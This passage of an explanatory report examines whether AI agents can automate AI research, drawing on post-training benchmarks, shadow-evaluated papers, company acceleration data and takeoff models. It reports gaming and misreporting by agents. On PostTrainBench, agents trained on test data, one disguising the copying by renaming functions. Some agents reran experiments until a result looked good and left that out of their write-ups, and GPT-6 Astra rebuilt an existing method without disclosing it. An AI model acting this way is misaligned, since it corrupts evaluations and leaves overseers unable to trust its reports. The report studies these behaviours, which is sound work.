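| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
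| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

Much of this improvement came from learning to answer in the right format. The science questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%. The base models scored far below that because they often gave no usable answer. A model that learned only to name an option at random would close 60% of the gap, which is almost exactly what Opus 4.6's training achieved.

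The "better prompt" column supports the same conclusion. Instead of training the base models, Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples and dropped the chat formatting that base models handle badly. This alone raised the average to 18.1%, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from Opus 4.6's training. If we leave out function calling, none of the agents clearly beat the better prompt. The agents' training of the models still had some value, since the resulting models could answer without the extra help, but it added little knowledge or reasoning ability that the base models lacked.

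Format matters in other tests too. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an agent raised a small Llama model's score on a multiple-choice science test from 5.3% to 72.6%, largely because the original model wrote free-form text instead of choosing an answer. When the starting model already scored near the top, gains were as small as 1.6 points. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that agents typically begin by matching prompts and templates to the benchmark and turn to the remaining errors only later. Progress is therefore likely to look fast at first and then slow down, even if the agents' skill stays the same. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing format and instruction-following, and thought reaching 50% would probably take harder methods.

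### Does the ranking follow general capability?

A model's ability to train other models broadly grows with its general capability. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took the top places, and several Chinese models barely improved on the base models. The order among the top five agents is uncertain, however, because they scored between 19.7% and 23.2% and their averages varied by about 2 points from run to run.

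Comparing models from the same developer in the same scaffold removes some of the other differences.

| Earlier and later model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9.9% → 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 17.1% → 23.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 14.9% → 21.6% |
| GLM 4.7 → GLM 5 | OpenCode | 7.5% → 13.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking → Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 7.2% → 10.3% |
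| MiniMax M2.1 → MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode | 9.3% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Codex | 21.4% → 20.2% |

Six of the seven later models did better, and four of them gained between 6 and 7 points. This is fairly good evidence for the ordering reading. The slope is harder to estimate. Opus 4.6 is about five ECI points above Opus 4.5, so in that pair one ECI point corresponded to a little over one point on PostTrainBench. But Opus 4.5's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and OpenAI's models show no upward trend. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which is older than both OpenAI models in the table, scored 19.7%.

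The choice of scaffold could matter more than a new generation of model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, while Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Claude Code. More reasoning didn't consistently help. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's from 19.7% to 17.2%, perhaps because it had to compress its working notes more often as its transcripts got longer.

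### Beating the official version

In three cases, a model trained by an agent beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version. On graduate-level science, an agent-trained Gemma scored 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version, but with 448 questions that difference could easily be chance.

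The function-calling results are impressive given how little computing the agents used, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. However, the companies that did the official post-training were building general assistants, while the agents needed to do well on only one test. An engineer with the same narrow goal would be a better comparison, but PostTrainBench doesn't include one.

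Rule-breaking adds some doubt about the results. The function-calling dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. A language model judge checked every run for violations, and flagged runs received the base model's score. The 89% run presumably passed this check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

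Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, also had the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one run it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes to exploit, a behavior known as specification gaming. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second without any violations.

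The penalty can make a capable agent look worse than it is. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, so most of those runs probably counted as no improvement. That may be why it averaged 24.7% on this test while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 40.2%. The measured slope therefore depends partly on how often agents cheat and how often the judge catches them.

### Matching an expert recipe

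*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) has a better human baseline. In this test, agents trained GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already solve 33 of 100 software problems from SWE-bench. Before training, the model scored 38.4% overall on those problems and 73 other tasks. Miles, a training recipe built by experts, raised that score by 15.5 points.

| Trained by | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Expert recipe (Miles) | +15.5 points |
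| Claude Opus 5.5 | +14.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +14.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +13.4 points |
| Seven agents using models with downloadable weights | +0.8 to +5.8 points |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex | −20.2 points |

The three best agents were statistically indistinguishable from the recipe. Opus 5.5's model did better than the recipe's on 18 tasks and worse on 18. A test of this size could miss a true difference of about 7 points, so the result shows only that these agents roughly matched the recipe. Still, they were training a model that already worked and had much less to gain from a simple change of format, which makes this stronger evidence of skill than most of the PostTrainBench gains.

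The results again separate broad tiers of models. All eight agents built on downloadable models did significantly worse than the recipe, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. The gap between the tiers is much larger than any difference within the top group, which suggests that gains may jump once a model is reliable enough to do the whole job. But eleven agents and one target model are too few to establish how gains change with capability.

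MiniMax M3's results show how much the starting model matters. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists M3 at 37.1% on its *PostTrainBench* page, far above Opus 4.6's score in March. If the conditions were the same, M3 is good at turning base models into usable ones. But it seriously damaged a model that already worked, making it worse on 44 tasks and better on only 8.

Other agents have also made models worse. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested three agent systems at training three small models in five fields, such as medicine. The models' scores changed by an average of +2.3 points with Claude Code, +0.6 with Codex and −0.3 with a system called CheetahClaw. These figures are for the saved version of each model that did best on practice tests. The version an agent handed back was often worse than this one, because later rounds of training undid earlier gains. An agent that kept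 better track of its results could avoid some of this loss without being better at training.

Only one of these experiments comes close to literal self-improvement. In *RSIGym* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B acted as the researcher and tried to improve a copy of itself. It trained candidates on several hundred examples and chose between them using only six tasks. On the full set of 37 tasks, the system it selected scored 0.004 lower than the original on a scale from 0 to 1, which is effectively no change. A single run with a mid-sized model is weak evidence of what a frontier model would achieve, but it shows that a model can complete the whole process without producing a better system.

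### Inventing a training method

Nearly all the agents in these tests relied on methods that people had already developed. On PostTrainBench, every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. Agents usually revised their data and settings instead of switching methods. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably carried out the strategies they chose and improved the base models on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that execution is no longer the main constraint, which suggests that agents are now limited mainly by their choice of strategy.

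Existing benchmarks may encourage this caution. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) points out that supervised fine-tuning alone does well on them, so an agent has little reason to attempt anything harder.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent training methods. The researchers chose a technique people had recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to beat a strong existing training method. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the budget for one PostTrainBench job.

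On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and it had rerun nearly identical experiments until one gave a good result. When Epoch AI excluded the reruns and compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

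Reruns can make a useless method look good. If random variation gives each training run's score a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Someone would therefore have to check an agent's claims before using its method, which takes some of the human time that automation is meant to save.

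Comparing the two models shows almost nothing about how the ability to train other models changes with general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Sol an ECI of 162, about the same as Fable 5's. Since the models are so similar in capability and there is only one result from each, the gap between 15% and zero could be chance.

The comparison can't extend to newer models, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. So agents had trouble executing a method even when they didn't have to invent it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents execute reliably,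 unless that reliability is limited to familiar methods such as supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic's agents, however, outperformed two researchers on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from the flawed labels of a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could measure their progress directly, and they were compared with a week of human tuning, whereas Epoch AI compared its agents with a successful new invention. Both results could easily be right, since Epoch AI's standard was much harder to meet.

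### Rankings that change with the clock

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* compares newer models over a full day. Its 29 machine-learning tasks go beyond post-training and include, for example, making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. Every model uses the same scaffold. Agents see their scores on one set of data, while the ranking depends on hidden data. The main measure is the average hidden-test reward over the run:

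AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the reward for the agent's best solution so far, Δtᵢ is how long that solution stays the best, and T is the length of the run. On most tasks, a reward of 0.5 means the agent matched a strong reference solution.

Suppose agent A immediately reaches 0.4 and stays there, while agent B stays at 0.2 for six hours and then reaches 0.5. A has the higher average after 12 hours (0.40 to 0.35), but B has the higher average after 24 (0.425 to 0.40). In the real test, GPT-6 Astra had the better solutions for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. Fable's average over the whole run didn't pass Astra's until around hour 22, and then only narrowly, so a 12-hour test would have ranked Astra higher.

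Lee puts Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but three points behind on the ECI's software engineering version. The final ranking therefore matches coding ability better than general capability, but both gaps are too small to be strong evidence.

The models also differed in how often they only adjusted settings. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 55.5% of rounds, Astra in 27.5% and Fable 5.1 in 7%. The gap could reflect a difference in judgment or in how the models submit their work. Bespoke Labs notes that Sol submits far more often, while Claude models sometimes test several variants privately before submitting one. Across all the models, those that submitted more solutions did not score higher.

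Models that can keep making progress benefit more from longer runs. On PostTrainBench, agents scored 10–12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit. Many agents stopped well before the limit, so their scores partly measure persistence. Future tests may be far longer. OpenRSI, a group building a benchmark for AI research agents, plans a post-training task that uses 20,864 H100-hours per run, about seven times the compute allowed in Epoch AI's test.

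METR suggests that researchers could apply the expenditure horizon to existing benchmarks such as MLE-bench to find out when an agent is better value for money than a person. A larger budget would still not show this.

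## Does the skill carry over to real AI research?

Speedruns, matches and post-training tests all give an agent a score to improve. Researchers often have no such score and must decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to abandon an approach. In a detailed test of this open-ended work, agents from mid-2026 handled the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected. However, models do seem to be speeding up research inside AI companies. An outside review estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. The two results are compatible because people at Anthropic still direct most of the work.

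### Unpublished papers as a test

One way to test an AI system's research ability is to submit its papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance is weak evidence of that ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

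Kirgis and colleagues instead propose a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it started with. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. Each had $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credits for GPUs, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension.

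The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable final version. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Eleven answered a question about errors, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was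 30%.

A few results in the papers did interest the reviewers. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

### Good ideas, dropped too early

Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up on them. Because they started with their most ambitious idea and abandoned each one in turn, they ended up with the least interesting one.

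The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided that the detector it was trying to build could not exist and wrote a paper arguing this. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work.

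A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, also reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the objections that human experts later made, mixed with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the criticism called for a different experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

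If a model can judge research better than it can do research, a developer could use its judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer may reject everything. It would need to accept some good papers before anyone could trust its judgments as a reward.

The researchers found no significant specification gaming in the shadow evaluations, unlike in the CIFAR-10 speedrun and PostTrainBench. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Open-ended tasks have fewer loopholes to exploit, but it is also much harder for an agent to tell whether it is making progress on them. In the speedrun, an agent with poor judgment can try a hundred changes and keep whichever ones save time. The shadow evaluations had no such test for whether a question was interesting or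 a dataset was adequate.

The same difficulty arose in a related attempt to improve a component. After some pilot runs, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the agents' scaffold. Fable put too much weight on a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, Fable had a clear score to improve, but here it had to work out from the logs what counted as an improvement.

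### How far two rejections go

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and surveyed collaborators with different views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to abandon an early conclusion.

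The scaffold may have contributed to these failures. The OpenClaw bug forced the tables agent to restart from its notes 14 times and the personas agent five times, but their papers had similar faults. A reader's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues more broadly that budgeting time, keeping track of goals and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as the model. If so, a better scaffold could fix some of these failures without any increase in the model's general capability.

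To check this, the researchers repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own scaffold, Codex. Sol made nearly all the same mistakes, though it did find a dataset in which the change in the data was real. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. The scaffold therefore probably isn't the main explanation, but one extra run can't rule out that a much better scaffold would help.

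These experiments also provide little evidence about how research skill changes with general capability. Opus 4.8 wrote better papers with extra-high reasoning than with reasoning turned off, which weakly suggests that more capable systems do better. Otherwise, both models failed. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI R&D. A developer can therefore choose to weaken the link between general capability and design skill, at least for outside users.

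Even if the failures persist, they may not hold back AI progress much. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies can improve efficiency, which is easy to measure, without open-ended research by agents. They doubt that this would lead to explosive progress, because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

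1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them on engineering. Making the engineering a hundred times as fast shortens the project to 50.5 days, so the speedup is only about 2. But if engineering takes 90 of the 100 days, the same improvement makes the project more than nine times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of frontier research consists of work that agents can do, and company data offer some evidence about that.

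### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes in unusual detail how AI performs on the company's own research tasks. A November update reported that the success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 25% for code that runs finished models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

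The doubling supports the ordering reading, since OpenAI's models became more capable over those seven months. Success rates also vary widely by kind of work, so a single figure for "research ability" hides most of the variation. For example, watching a training run for signs of trouble and writing code to serve a model both count as AI R&D, but their success rates differ by more than 50 points.

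The rise could overstate or understate the improvement because employees choose which tasks to give the models. In the table, two invented companies each give their models a mix of easy and hard tasks.

| Company and month | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, March | 60% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| A, October | 60% | 20% | 65% | 46% |
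| B, March | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| B, October | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |

At company A, the models didn't improve. Employees learned which tasks the models could do and stopped giving them the others, so the overall success rate nearly doubled. At company B, the models improved on both easy and hard tasks, but employees gave them more of the hard ones, so the overall success rate fell. Both habits are plausible at a real company, and their effects may partly cancel out.

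A shift between categories of work can't explain the whole rise in OpenAI's data if the two extremes describe tasks of the same length in October and 25% is the lowest rate for any kind of work. Even a mix made up entirely of that lowest-scoring work would then have scored above March's 23%. But the tasks within a category could still have become easier. Testing old and new models on the same fixed set of past tasks would be a cleaner measure.

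In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The usual conversion from ECI scores to METR's time horizons predicts tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from different ways of measuring. METR's times are for a skilled programmer, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a gap of three or four times. The 80% threshold also makes the models look weaker than a lower one would. OpenAI's models succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% success would be roughly two hours. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of project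 that a company can hand over to a model. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted, so design skill in practice may rise less steeply than the ECI suggests.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

Success rates on separate tasks don't show whether an AI company is making faster progress. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

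METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's more cautious overall conclusion. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

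The result was higher than several people had expected. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speedup, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The figure depends heavily on which models METR includes. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

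Including them makes sense, because companies make progress between releases. But it could bias the comparison if the two periods use different kinds of dates. Suppose the data lists older models by release date and recent ones by the date training finished, three months before release. The recent models would then seem to have arrived sooner, even if the company was working at the same pace as before.

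Other choices affect the estimate even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One likely reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic started behind its rivals. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks much of the apparent acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

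The estimate is a ratio, so a slow start can raise it considerably. If a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, its progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. But if 10 points was unusually slow and 13.5 would have been normal, the same recent progress is only 1.4 times the normal pace. The first ratio describes how much Anthropic's pace has changed, while the second is more useful for judging whether AI has made AI research in general faster.

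The index also covers only tasks with answers that a program can check, which is the kind of work where AI helps most. Developers can use agents to search for whatever raises scores on such tasks. If agents speed up progress on checkable tasks but not on open-ended ones, the index will rise faster than the models' broader usefulness. METR lists this focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate may be too high. The estimate may also be too low, for example if METR has underestimated how quickly Anthropic is automating more of its research.

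### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

On the simplest reading, a speedup of 1.9 means that Anthropic's pace has increased by 0.9 times its old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it has added 0.72 times the old pace, and without it the company would be moving at about 1.18 times the old pace. If the same share applied to the estimate of 1.4, AI would have added only 0.32. At the ends of the range that Lorica reports, 1.1 and 2.9, AI would have added 0.08 or 1.52. The uncertainty about the speedup matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share of it.

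Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages and was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

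The conclusion still has some value despite the redactions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, saw far more than any outsider had before, and was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on hidden evidence. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain unsure how to interpret that evidence, so seeing the full report might not settle the question.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious until recently. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR reviewed the public report and a private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

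### Code counts and staff surveys

It is hard to estimate research progress from more direct measures of AI's help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

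Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers. A textbook model gives a sense of the argument, though it isn't necessarily one that Kwa used. Suppose research output is proportional to

code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of code. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. That is 2.0 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times as much code would mean eight times as much research.

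The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. But language models can write longer code for the same job, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. If half of the new code adds nothing, the increase in useful code is fourfold, and the model with s at one third gives 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. More output per researcher also may not speed up the whole company by the same amount, because researchers may have to wait for processors to run their experiments.

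Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure was about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. This fits the ordering reading, because employees gave higher estimates when using the more capable model. But METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, since employees gave them with little thought and a person's speed on individual tasks differs from the company's overall speed.

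METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys. Even the increase from about 6 to 12 may reflect growing enthusiasm or a change in the work that people choose to do. If AI makes a chart quick to produce, an engineer may count the hours it would have taken by hand, even though they would have skipped the chart without AI.

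### Assistance and autonomy

AI agents can greatly speed up a company's work while still being poor independent researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are still limited, although METR saw signs that these contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

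This fits the shadow evaluations, where agents proposed sensible ideas and ran experiments competently but chose weak tests and stuck with bad directions. An experienced researcher who checked in twice a day could have corrected many of those mistakes in minutes, by rejecting a dataset or sending the agent back to its second idea. General capability might therefore speed up research long before it lets an agent do research alone.

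Models nonetheless appear to be directing more of the research at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The increase is striking, but "led" is a matter of judgment. If an engineer describes a bug and Claude finds the cause, fixes it and tests the result, a rater could reasonably say that either of them led. The ratings may also favour models from the rater's own family. Even an accurate share of tasks wouldn't measure how much Claude contributes to progress. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people lead the few that determine how good the next model will be, and METR's interviews suggest roughly this.

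The share could also rise without any increase in design skill. Between February and August, Anthropic's models became more capable, but its employees also gained experience delegating to them. The share would rise if managers let Claude run longer jobs without approval, even if Claude was no better at those jobs.

### Why a faster company is indirect evidence

Measuring design skill requires a fixed starting point and a fixed budget, but a company keeps changing both. It hires researchers, buys processors, adopts new training methods and replaces its models with better ones, often within the same few months. If progress then doubles, the doubling alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

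Spending is the most obvious rival explanation. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company could scale up training compute at the usual rate while spending much more on staff, data or small experiments.

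New methods can have the same effect. The earlier acceleration that Epoch AI links to reasoning models came from a better way to train and use language models, which people developed without AI doing much of the research. If one company made a similar discovery, its faster progress could look like the result of better AI assistants, especially if it kept the method secret.

A better model may help researchers work faster, but it also attracts customers, whose payments fund more staff and processors. Some of the resulting progress would depend on the model but not on its skill at research. Companies can also run many more copies of a model, so an agent no better than last year's could contribute ten times as much if the company spends ten times as much on running it.

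Counting discoveries across a whole field avoids some of these difficulties, since it doesn't rely on benchmarks or on one company's private data. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush listed in METR's *Notes*, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have increased the rate. Counting discoveries measures the purpose of research more directly than counting code does. But the count also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish, and a trivial discovery may count as much as a major one.

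An AI company already has most of what it needs to run a much better test. It could randomly assign some research teams to use the previous generation's model for a month or two, while giving every team the same computing budget and keeping its staff unchanged. Independent judges who didn't know which model each team had used could then rate the results. Comparing three or four generations of models would also give a rough estimate of how much AI-assisted research improves as models become more capable. Teams would probably resist giving up the better model, and a month may be too short for research to produce results.

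## How do forecasters model the link, and would it make progress accelerate?

To predict how fast AI will advance, forecasters have to assume how quickly AI gets better at research as it becomes more capable. They then compare that rate with how quickly further progress gets harder. If AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty, each advance arrives sooner than the one before, even without extra people or processors. Some published estimates imply that progress would accelerate in this way and others imply that it wouldn't, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

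### A slope for research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explicitly models how steeply AI's research skill rises with its general capability. The model splits research skill into coding and research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Once AI has taken over the coding, processors limit the number of experiments, so the group expects taste to drive most of any further acceleration.

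The model measures an AI's capability by effective compute, the amount of computing needed to produce an equally good AI with present-day training methods. A company can increase effective compute by using more processors or by finding better methods, which raise software efficiency.

The model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value by about 1.5. In the model, AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute, even after it passes the best humans.

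The group set this slope using historical data on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various metrics. This assumes that taste improves at about the same pace as the skills those metrics measure. The shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt this, since the agents in them ran experiments competently but dropped good ideas too early.

At the model's median settings, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, and difficulty doubles 0.315 times for each doubling of software efficiency. With a fixed number of processors, taste therefore doubles only after about four doublings of efficiency, a 16-fold increase. By then, further gains are 2.4 times as hard to find. Researchers who are twice as good at a job that is 2.4 times as hard progress at 83% of their earlier speed, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer. In general,

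time for next doubling / time for previous doubling = 2^(β/m − 1)

where m is the 0.248 and β is the 0.315. The table keeps β fixed and changes only the slope.

| Standard deviations of taste gained per tenfold effective compute | m | Each doubling of taste, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 65% longer |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 35% longer |
| 1.35 (the model's median) | 0.25 | 20% longer |
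| 2.0 | 0.37 | 9% shorter |
| 3.0 | 0.55 | 26% shorter |

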